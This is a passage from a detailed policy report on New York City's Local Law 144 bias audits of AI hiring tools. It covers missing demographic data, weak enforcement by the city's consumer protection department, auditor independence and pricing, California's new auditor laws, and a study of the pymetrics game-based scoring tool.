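The 70% adds up worst cases that can't all be true, because the same 40 people can't all be Asian women and also all be Black men, so it doesn't estimate how many tools are biased. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. They chose this assumption because it requires no guess about who withholds information. The calculation shows that the published figures alone often can't rule out a ratio below 0.8.

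The 28% rests on a more plausible division of the applicants, but that division may still be wrong. People from some groups may be more reluctant to state their race, and the researchers took earlier work to suggest that the unknown applicants would probably not mirror the known ones. The calculation also keeps the worst-case assumption that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in one group while the top group's rate stayed the same. If the tool had rejected the unknown applicants in every group, all the rates would have fallen by the same proportion and the ratios would not have changed.

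Neither figure is a strict maximum, because the top group's published rate could also be wrong. If that group is small and includes some of the unknown applicants whom the tool selected, its true rate is higher than published, and every other group's true ratio is lower.

Auditors could reduce much of this uncertainty with information they usually have. A tool produces a result for every applicant, so an auditor can normally count how many of the applicants who didn't state their race or sex were selected. In the example, that count raises the lowest possible ratio from 0.65 to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish the count, along with a range for every ratio.

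Missing information affects some kinds of audit less. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to test audits that recommend one of several methods for reducing bias. Hiding some or all of the race and sex data from the methods changed the recommendation 37% of the time. But rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random starting point changed it 54% of the time, partly because each run drew a different sample. Tomar always measured the results with complete data, though, which New York's auditors cannot do. Tomar also ignored groups with fewer than 25 people, a safeguard that New York's rules lack.

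### Audits since November 2024

Nobody appears to have published a count of audits made after November 2024. *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), a study of a public employment agency, still relies on the collection of 116. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits* lists the public tracker as active and last modified in March 2026, but gives no total.

Individual audits show that some companies still follow the law and that the tools are changing. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (November 12, 2024) covers software from the vendor Gem that uses a large language model to score résumés against criteria a recruiter sets. The software company Okta has posted this audit on its careers site. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (June 2026) covers an automated interviewer made by Eightfold AI.

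Employers also continue to rely on audits of a vendor's product. The trading firm Jump Trading posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), which describes an Eightfold model that rates how well a candidate matches a job. Another company posted an audit of the same model with the same date, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025). The model gives one of only 11 scores, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, so many applicants may share the median score. The scoring rate is the share of applicants above the median, so it could be well below half for the whole sample.

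Some employers may have published audits without being required to, because the law did not cover their tools. In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), a July audit on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, BABL AI treated the software as if the law applied but declined to decide whether it did.

Companies sometimes present audit results as a pass. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026) announces "We passed" above the results of a March 2026 audit by BABL AI. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the claim refers to the auditor's own criteria. Gerchick and colleagues had noticed passing verdicts in BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's model, even though race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result. However, a page for a July 2026 audit by Eightfold AI states that no audit can certify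 a model as free of bias.

### What the audits can show about discrimination

A published audit is most useful when it shows a low ratio based on many applicants and little missing data. Chance and missing data are then unlikely to explain the low ratio, so a regulator or a rejected applicant has good reason to ask the employer for its records, though the ratio alone doesn't establish unlawful discrimination.

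A high ratio offers much less reassurance, because it may come from pooled data or from a scoring cutoff that the employer never uses. Totals can also hide gaps between kinds of jobs, as *Applied and Filtered* found at the employment agency. Readers also don't know where the applicants came from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, noticed that the mix of groups in some published audits did not look like New York's. They want audits to use only the past 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to the city. This would make results easier to compare but leave smaller employers with very few applicants to count.

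Audits may omit ratios for small groups, because a rule lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous people. According to census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial women each make up less than 2% of New York's population, as do men in each of these groups. If a company's applicants mirrored the city's population, its auditor could exclude all six groups from the combined comparison of race and sex.

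Readers also have to trust the data that a company gives its auditor. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell auditing software through their firm Eticas, propose that regulators pick a small share of audits at random and repeat them in full, working with the developers and the auditor to run the system itself. Companies that supplied false data would then face some risk of exposure.

The law may have changed employers' behaviour in ways that the published ratios don't show. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to measure their tools' results and consider whether they need the tools. But if an employer replaces its software with human recruiters, nobody can tell whether hiring becomes fairer, because no law requires the employer to publish impact ratios for human decisions. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 and asks for a human reviewer could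 face a larger disparity. *Null Compliance* therefore recommends that employers also publish results for the alternative process.

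## How New York City enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, spends most of its time on other laws. It licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces rules on deceptive sales, shift schedules, paid leave and delivery workers' pay. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reports that in 2025 the department carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations and secured $47.5 million for workers and consumers. One settlement with Starbucks over workers' schedules accounted for $38.9 million of that.

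Mayor Bill de Blasio's outgoing administration gave the department no new resources for the hiring law, according to Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, given to the City Council in June 2025. Mayuga, who then led the department, described it as "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had advised on the rules, and the department had held roundtables, published an FAQ and told business associations and community groups about the law. Mayuga called this an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

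### Why candidates rarely complain

The number of complaints matters because the department mostly relies on them to find violations. The law allows it to look for violations itself, but it rarely does, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

Complaints are effective in much of the department's other work. A barista whose manager changes a shift at short notice knows about it immediately, and so do the other baristas. But a rejected job applicant may not know that software scored the application, let alone how it scored other applicants. The applicant also can't see how much weight the recruiter gave the score, which determines whether the law applies.

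| What the employer does | What a candidate can see | Who could spot a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a covered tool but posts no audit | A notice without results | The candidate |
| Posts a defective audit | A table of figures | Someone who knows the rules |
| Uses a covered tool and posts nothing | Nothing | An official who asks for the employer's records |
| Uses software outside the law and posts nothing | Nothing | Nobody, because there is no violation |

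Candidates are therefore more likely to catch an employer that obeyed half of the law than one that ignored it completely. Outsiders cannot tell the cases in the last two rows apart, a problem called null compliance.

Even a candidate who suspects a violation has little to gain by reporting it. The city keeps any fine, and the employer does not have to reconsider the application.

### The test calls

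The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and tried to file complaints themselves. DLA Piper, which advises employers on the law, and Timko and Schmidt have summarised the findings. Both firms may gain business when employers expect stricter enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main points.

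The staff called 311, the city's hotline for information and complaints, about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The department's website also gave no specific instructions for complaining about these tools.

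*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, reports that the department received two complaints in the two years and that three of 12 test calls went to the right place. The call figures match DLA Piper's percentage.

The faulty hotline probably explains only part of the shortage of complaints, and most candidates with grounds for a complaint probably never tried to make one. If a quarter of genuine complaints got through, two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts. Twelve calls are a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%, which would mean between four and 36 attempts. These estimates are rough because some people may have complained online. But even 36 attempts would be very few in a city where a single hospital group can receive hundreds of thousands of job applications in a year.

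The department had not studied why it received so few complaints, and it kept incomplete records of what they were about and how they ended. Timko and Schmidt write that "many complaints are unresolved or inadequately reviewed", which is hard to reconcile with a total of two, unless they are counting other complaints or the test calls.

### The review of 32 companies

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published an audit and found one case of non-compliance. It took the companies' names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

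Timko and Schmidt sort these into four kinds:

- the quality of the bias audit
- the independence of the auditor
- the data or method
- the way the employer posted the results

They do not give a number for each kind of problem, so it is hard to tell from the total of 17 how serious the problems were. A missing date on a web page would be easy to correct, while an auditor with a financial interest in the tool would cast doubt on the whole audit. The total also counts problems rather than companies, and one bad audit could account for several.

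All 17 are potential violations. The Comptroller can criticise the department but does not decide whether an employer has broken the city's law, and neither account includes any later confirmation of the violations. DCI Consulting has a further interest, because employers have published its audits of HireVue's tools. Timko and Schmidt don't say whether any of the 17 problems concerned DCI's work.

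Still, there are good reasons to trust the higher count. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for this kind of review but did not use it or consult the Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations. Academic researchers had also found obvious gaps in published audits, such as missing dates that the law requires. If the 32 companies' audits were at all similar, a reviewer with a checklist should have found far more than one problem.

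Both counts covered 32 companies that had all published an audit, so the review could not find employers that used a covered tool and published nothing. It tested the quality of audits among companies that had made some effort to comply.

The Comptroller's staff looked for other employers in discrimination cases brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. These can name companies that make or use hiring software. The department did not routinely follow such leads or track when each employer's next annual audit was due. It took few enforcement actions in the two years, and Timko and Schmidt report that it did not check afterwards whether the employers had fixed the problems.

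### The department's reply

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and acknowledged that the audit had provided useful insights.

It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to:

- explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from start to finish
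- consult the Office of Technology and Innovation and review published audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and read the technical documentation

The agency declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violators without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might look at some of them. Presumably, one of these three recommendations is the one it accepted in part.

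The claim about non-compliance is literally true but weak. The department's evidence came from a complaint system that lost most of the test calls and a review limited to companies that had published audits. Neither could have revealed widespread non-compliance among employers that published no audits.

Nobody else has proved widespread non-compliance either. The Cornell study found few audits, but most of the employers that replied said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not check this. The department can check, because its commissioner has the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. It could pick 50 large employers at random and ask each one which hiring tools it uses and how recruiters weigh the results. The answers would give the first real estimate of the compliance rate. The department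 is unlikely to do this because it refuses to search for violators, so it can continue to say that it has no evidence.

The argument about resources is stronger. In March 2026 the department had 387 people working on its own duties. Deciding whether the law covers a tool is "highly fact-specific", according to DLA Piper, so an investigator may have to interview recruiters and examine how they made individual decisions. The fines are small by the department's standards, and none of the money would go to rejected candidates. An official who wants to recover money for workers has good reason to pursue another case like the one against Starbucks instead.

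But lack of money doesn't explain why the department didn't use its own workbook or ask another city office for help. Some searches would also cost little. An official could spend an afternoon writing to the dozen or so employers that posted an audit for 2023 but apparently none for 2024, asking whether they still use the tool. The promise to monitor annual audits should cover these cases, but it won't help find employers that never published an audit.

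Rare enforcement also makes the fines a weaker deterrent. If an employer thinks it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, even the maximum of $547,500 for a year of violations has an expected cost of only $5,475. Some experts had predicted that many employers would ignore the law if the city took no action, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

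The city's slow progress on other AI recommendations is a reason for caution about whether the department will carry out the ones it accepted. In 2023 the Comptroller made recommendations on how city agencies govern their own use of AI, which is separate from Local Law 144. By April 2026 the city had only partly implemented them, as City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported.

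### Enforcement in 2026

The department changed direction in January 2026, when Zohran Mamdani became mayor and Sam Levine took over as commissioner. Levine had run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. In a speech in the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

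The department also has more money. In a second *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given in May, Levine reported a planned budget of $78.5 million and permission to employ 561 people, the most in the department's history, although it then employed only 409. The city plans to add 181 positions by the 2029 fiscal year. Levine said the first 77 would help implement "major new laws", which gives little reason to expect that many of them will work on a hiring law passed in 2021.

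A new Research and Analytics Division could in principle supply the statistical skills that the department lacked. An analyst who can reconstruct unpaid wages from a company's records could also recalculate an impact ratio. So far the division has worked on pay, helping to recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* describes its head's plans to strengthen wage and hour enforcement.

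The department does not appear to have announced any fine, lawsuit or settlement under Local Law 144 in 2026. Levine's testimonies in March and May list actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company, a solar company and a used-car dealer, but none under the hiring law. They also list actions against three employment agencies, but for charging job seekers illegal advance fees. The department may have conducted investigations that it has not made public, or employers may have corrected problems after a private warning.

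The list also shows that the department can act without waiting for complaints. In early 2026 it sent notices reminding various industries of their legal duties and sent inspectors across the city to check on tax preparers. It also published a benchmarking report to support what Levine called a "data-driven enforcement strategy" for the city's law on paid and unpaid time off. A similar effort for hiring software would have to begin with letters to employers, because an inspector who visits an office can't see how a recruiter uses a score.

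In the first half of the year, Levine worked on rules for hotel fees, subscriptions and debt collection. By November the department had also proposed rules on AI chatbots and on hidden fees more generally. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots in case the department asks about them.

The department may still lack expertise. When the Council considered a bill to restrict face recognition and other biometric technology in March, Levine said in *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) that the department had no "experience or expertise" to regulate the technology. Mayuga had said much the same about AI nine months earlier.

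### Bills in the City Council

The New York City Council has considered several measures related to these problems. The first to become law, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own workers. The original bill would have created a task force that included the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but the final version gives the study to the city's technology department and sets no deadline. The law does not change what private employers must do.

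Another bill, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office of artificial intelligence oversight inside the department. The office would run an online portal for complaints about AI, recommend enforcement actions and refer complaints to other agencies. This could prevent some of the confusion the test callers experienced, but candidates would still have to know that something was wrong. The bill refers to violations of "consumer protection laws", so it might not cover a complaint about a hiring tool. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

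On October 5, 2026, the Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills that included rewards for whistleblowers and a right to sue, according to *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). Tomkowitz wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes both measures, and argues that they could encourage speculative lawsuits without making AI safer. Tomkowitz does not say whether they would apply to hiring software. If they did, rewarding whistleblowers would suit this law better than relying on complaints from candidates, because a recruiter knows whether the software's score decides who gets an interview and may also know that the company has no audit.

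The package also includes Introduction 2602, which would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. This resembles the original 2020 version of Local Law 144, which placed the duty to audit on vendors. The Chamber objects that the requirement would amount to government approval before use and would cover low-risk software. It prefers risk assessments and documentation, limited to high-risk uses. But a rule that applies before sale has a practical advantage for an enforcement agency, because an official could ask a vendor for proof of validation without first working out how much weight each customer gives to a score.

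## Who performs the audits, what they cost and what data they need

Three specialist firms wrote more than half of the 44 published New York bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each wrote 20% and BABL AI wrote 16%, while eight other auditors wrote the rest. The three firms' shares of the whole market may differ because some clients never publish their audits.

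The city requires auditors to be independent but does not require a licence, qualification or experience. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked in this market or knew the law's history, between July 2023 and January 2024. Their backgrounds included statistics, software engineering, human resources, occupational psychology and law. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits did not take part. The interviews are good evidence of the problems auditors run into, but they can't show how common each problem is.

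The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor does. Between them, they sold four kinds of service:

- preparing a company for an audit, for example by organising its data
- carrying out the audit and writing the report
- advising the company on how to reduce a disparity
- certifying that an auditor did the work properly

Two interviewees who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should assess a system and never give advice. Others thought an auditor could do both. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it left auditors and their clients to settle such questions themselves.

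### Independence and the choice of data

The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. In the first months, some employers had another department do the audit, arguing that it was independent of the department using the tool. These audits probably broke the rules, because the City of New York had told auditors that a business using or developing a tool cannot audit it.

It is harder to judge whether auditors should also sell advice to the companies they audit. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York has no similar ban for bias auditors. Two people who sold wider advice on responsible AI said it earned them more than an audit would. A firm that hopes to win such work has a reason not to upset the client with a harsh audit. But one auditor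 said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and therefore the audit.

An employer could also shop around for a lenient auditor. The law requires it to publish only its most recent audit, so after a poor result it could hire a second firm and post that firm's result instead. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. But Gerchick and colleagues found that almost all the employers that followed a 2023 audit with a new one in 2024 kept the same auditor. That could mean employers rarely shop around, or that they had already found an auditor they liked.

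Changing the data may be an easier way to get a good result than changing the auditor. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely covers sampling, and that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said their own firm would never do this.

An employer can improve an audit result by choosing which records to include, without falsifying any of them. For example, a tool might select 500 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women over a year, for an impact ratio of 0.72. If it selected 100 of 200 men and 85 of 200 women in the spring, an audit limited to those months would produce a ratio of 0.85. The employer should explain why it chose that period, but readers would not see the figures for the rest of the year.

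The published audits show how much freedom auditors have in choosing data. Some of the 2024 reports used data from the same period as the 2023 report, some used newer data, and others combined the two. An audit that reuses the previous year's data cannot detect later changes.

### The work, step by step

Auditors described the question of whether an employer needs an audit as their first hurdle, because clients asked whether one was worth the money. Law firms might give an opinion on whether an audit is needed, but other auditors leave the question open, as in the audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector.

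The auditor then has to decide what to test. The law does not settle whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The choice can change the result. If a company uses three tools in a row, and each one passes 50% of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women, each tool has an impact ratio of 0.9. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 125 men and 91 women get through all three, so the combined ratio is 0.73.

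The auditor needs a record of what the tool did with each applicant. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and is not legally required to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some vendors let auditors query a limited part of a database instead.

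Employers can be just as reluctant to share data. One auditor said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and provided all of it only after the early results showed a problem. This skews results in the employer's favour, because a bad result that arose by chance is checked against more data, while a good one that arose by chance is reported without that check.

Auditors also differ in how much of the work they do themselves. BABL AI's *NYC Bias Audit* tells clients to submit their documentation for its auditors to "verify and validate". Clients don't have to install software or connect their systems to the auditor's, but the result depends heavily on the documentation they provide.

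The calculation is easy because it needs only counts and division, but one auditor objected to New York City's formula. Analysts traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data. The city's auditors instead compare every group with whichever one has the highest rate, which makes chance differences look larger. If a tool selects people from seven racial groups at the same underlying rate of 50%, and each group has 50 applicants, the highest observed rate will typically be about 60% and the lowest about 40%. Chance alone would then produce a lowest impact ratio of about 0.68.

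Finally, the auditor writes the report and shows it to the client. Some reports contain little more than the required tables, while others also review how the company manages its AI systems. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Nine interviewees called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they still had to address to satisfy their clients. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, quotes a person with experience at a vendor: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight".

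The audit process can still do some good inside a company. One auditor said it had produced a single document describing the client's AI system. Another interviewee thought such a document helped staff outside the technical team feel able to comment on how the company used AI.

### Asking for race and sex, or guessing them

Auditors need to know each applicant's race and sex, but many employers don't have this information. Some avoid collecting it because they think this protects them from accusations of discrimination, a lawyer told CFO, a publication for finance executives, in 2023. A tool can favour men by rewarding vocabulary or hobbies that are more common on their résumés, even if nobody records who is a man. Yet other employers told auditors that they could not be biased because they didn't hold the data.

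The best source of demographic data is the applicants themselves, even though some decline to answer. The alternative is to guess from their names. New York City's rules prohibit this, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that it still happens. The method works badly in such a diverse city because many people's race is hard to infer from their names. The study does not report how often the guesses were wrong.

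Even a moderate error rate in assigning people to groups could hide a large disparity. The table uses invented figures for two groups of equal size, A and B. It assumes that the auditor misclassifies the same share of each group and that these mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected.

| Share of applicants in the wrong group | Measured rate for A | Measured rate for B | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
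| None | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 48.5% | 36.5% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 47% | 38% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 1.00 |

Each wrong guess counts someone in the wrong group, which brings the two measured rates closer together. At an error rate of 20%, a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. At 50%, the guesses are no better than a coin toss and the measured disparity disappears.

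Mistakes in inferring race can also exaggerate a disparity. If a tool reacts to names, Black applicants whose names are common among White people may do better than other Black applicants. An auditor who infers race from names would count these applicants as White, which would make the gap between the groups look larger than it is.

One company had no data on sex and did not estimate it for each applicant. It assumed an even split between men and women in all its selection rates because the US population is about half male and half female. If an auditor counts half of the applicants and half of the people selected as women, the impact ratio is always 1, whatever the tool did.

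Groves suggests that vendors could host shared, secure stores of data for employers that don't collect their own. These stores would still depend on applicants answering honestly, and auditors would need a right to use them.

### Systems built by several companies

Audits become harder when several companies supply parts of a hiring system. One company's software might convert résumés into a standard format, while another's ranks them and the employer sets the cutoff score. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) examined how this affects audits. They searched three academic databases for research on AI hiring, bias and accountability, and read New York's law alongside the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 AI law. They did not test any hiring systems, so their argument about how such systems can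 fail does not show how often they do.

The paper's central claim is that bias can come from the way the parts interact, so testing each part separately may miss it. The paper gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Résumé-reading software leaves a blank wherever an applicant took a career break, as 10% of the men and 40% of the women did. It rejects nobody, so it has no selection rate to audit. The ranking software selects 50% of applicants with complete records, regardless of sex, but only 10% of those with a blank. Its vendor tested it on complete records and found an impact ratio of 1.

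Together, the two products select 460 of every 1,000 men and 340 of every 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.74. The company that reads the résumés never sees who gets an interview. The ranking company sees the blanks but may not know what caused them or which applicants are women. The employer sees that women get through less often than men but can't inspect either product.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. This is convincing about finding the causes of unequal outcomes, but too strong if it includes measuring them. The employer in the example could find the ratio of 0.74 by counting applicants and interviews, without understanding any of the software. It would be unable to do so only if it lacked applicant data, which can happen when a job platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed holds the data, because the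 platform has no obligation to share it.

Finding the cause matters because somebody has to fix it. The employer is legally responsible for discrimination but cannot change the ranking software. The vendor, which can, may blame the employer's cutoff or the other company's product. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend contracts that specify who must correct what, by when and at whose expense. They also want auditors to test the parts separately and together, which assumes an auditor with enough access could examine the whole system after all.

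A vendor may also change its product a month after the annual audit, and the old version may no longer exist when someone asks why it rejected them. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter and after each vendor update, along with a log of which version and cutoff produced each decision. The log would probably be cheap compared with the extra audits, and without it an auditor can't tell whether a year's data comes from one tool or several.

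### Prices and hours

No official estimate or academic study appears to give a reliable price for a New York bias audit, or the number of hours it takes. The available prices come from companies that sell audits. One of them, Bias Audit USA, charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Its article *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts complex work by large firms in the low to middle five figures and says that most firms publish no price. Another seller, SOMA, advertises an audit for $9,000 with a turnaround of 21 days.

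These are advertisements, and a seller has an interest in making its price look reasonable, but they give a rough idea of how much work a client can expect. If an auditor's time costs $150 an hour, a fee of $1,950 pays for 13 hours and a fee of $9,000 pays for 60. Thirteen hours might be enough to check a tidy spreadsheet, but would not be enough to argue with a vendor over access, trace the missing data and test several cutoffs.

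How long an audit takes depends mostly on the data. Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the EEOC whose firm carries out audits, estimated "a couple of weeks", or longer if the auditor has to make repeated requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023). That estimate covers the time from start to finish, and the auditor may spend much of it waiting. The advertised prices leave out the time the employer's staff have to spend finding records and negotiating with the vendor.

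California public bodies have estimated the costs of a broader bill, AB 1018, which covers automated decisions in fields such as housing, jobs and health care, but their estimates don't give a price per audit. The University of California's health system expected to pay more than $40 million at first and $24 million a year afterwards for audits, administration, staff training and changes to computer systems, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. The State Water Board expected costs in the millions of dollars a year, partly because it thought the bill might cover Excel workbooks, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1018* analysis.

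### Small employers

The fee weighs most heavily on employers that hire few people. At $9,000, an audit costs $1,800 per hire for a company that hires five people a year and $9 per hire for one that hires 1,000. Quarterly audits at the same price would quadruple these figures.

A small employer also gets less for its money, because it has too few applicants for a meaningful test. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the auditor needs about 190 applicants of each sex for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing seven racial groups, and then each combination of race and sex, takes far more applicants than most small companies have. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, told the publication CFO that small companies "won't have enough data to do a real audit", so they should push the requirement back on the vendor.

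This advice is sensible because a $9,000 audit shared among 300 customers costs each of them $30, and the vendor's combined data can reveal disparities that no small customer could detect. The main drawback is that a pooled figure can hide a problem at one company. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested that vendors publish the audits of all the employers that use their tools. Reporting a pooled result, followed by separate figures for each large customer, would serve small employers while keeping large employers' results visible.

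An employer that moves the work to the vendor still carries legal risk, because it answers for an outside firm's mistakes, as Bloomberg Government noted. A cheap audit may be a poor bargain for the employer too. For applicants it can be worse than no audit, because a reassuring figure may discourage them or a regulator from looking further. A weak audit saves the employer a few thousand dollars at most, and it could miss that a tool selects 35% of one group instead of 50%, a gap that denies 150 of every 1,000 applicants from that group a chance of a job.

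Fewer, more thorough audits would serve smaller employers better than many cheap ones. For standard software, the vendor would pay for an audit detailed enough for customers to rely on. An employer that changes the cutoff or combines several products would still need to check its own results, at least by counting who applies and who advances.

### Professional standards and California's new laws

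In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) called for formal evaluation of algorithm auditors and possibly accreditation. Two years later, Groves still found no formal standards of practice or certification schemes in the technology sector, so auditors chose their own criteria. One firm followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, and draft criteria from another organisation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* bases its criteria for New York audits on the text of the law and its writers' experience of testing systems for bias.

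Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed carried out audits and also offered to certify them, which shows why auditors' own standards are not enough. The researchers suggest an official body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. They also mention the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a new professional body that aims to set standards. A supervisory body would suit New York, where the enforcement department has little technical expertise. The European Union relies on separate assessment bodies for some products.

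California has gone furthest among the US states in these sources. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider an auditor's technical skill and conflicts of interest, and must have a procedure for suspending or removing an organization that misleads it.

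A designated auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying for a favorable result, but the auditor may still be influenced by the hope of being hired again. The law also does not require companies to use a designated auditor, or to have an audit at all.

SB 813 could apply to bias indirectly, although its text never mentions bias or discrimination and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as an AI safety law in a California Senate press release. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Because state law includes California's discrimination law, an audit of an employer's safeguards against biased hiring could qualify. A simple comparison of selection rates fits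 the definition less well, because it measures results rather than controls. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

From January 1, 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California to join a public registry first, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

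Registration may also raise prices. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large consultancy could afford that, but a firm selling audits for $1,950 would need to sell at least 26 a year to pay the fee.

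## Two independent studies with fuller data: pymetrics and a public employment agency

New York's published audits give totals that readers can't check against individual applications. Two studies from 2026 had access to records of individual applications. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. *Applied and Filtered* covers a public employment agency in Barcelona. In both studies, the totals looked fairly even, but some jobs had large gaps.

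### How the pymetrics tool scored people

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that the company designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. One game involved popping balloons, according to Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), an interview with the researchers. The games replaced a personality questionnaire, and the scoring model never received an applicant's name, race or sex.

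For each role, at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the same games. A model then learned to distinguish their play from that of random people in the vendor's database. It gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the tool recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, the tool recommended 58% of the applicants for a position.

Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a likely rejection, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers did not see whom employers interviewed or hired.

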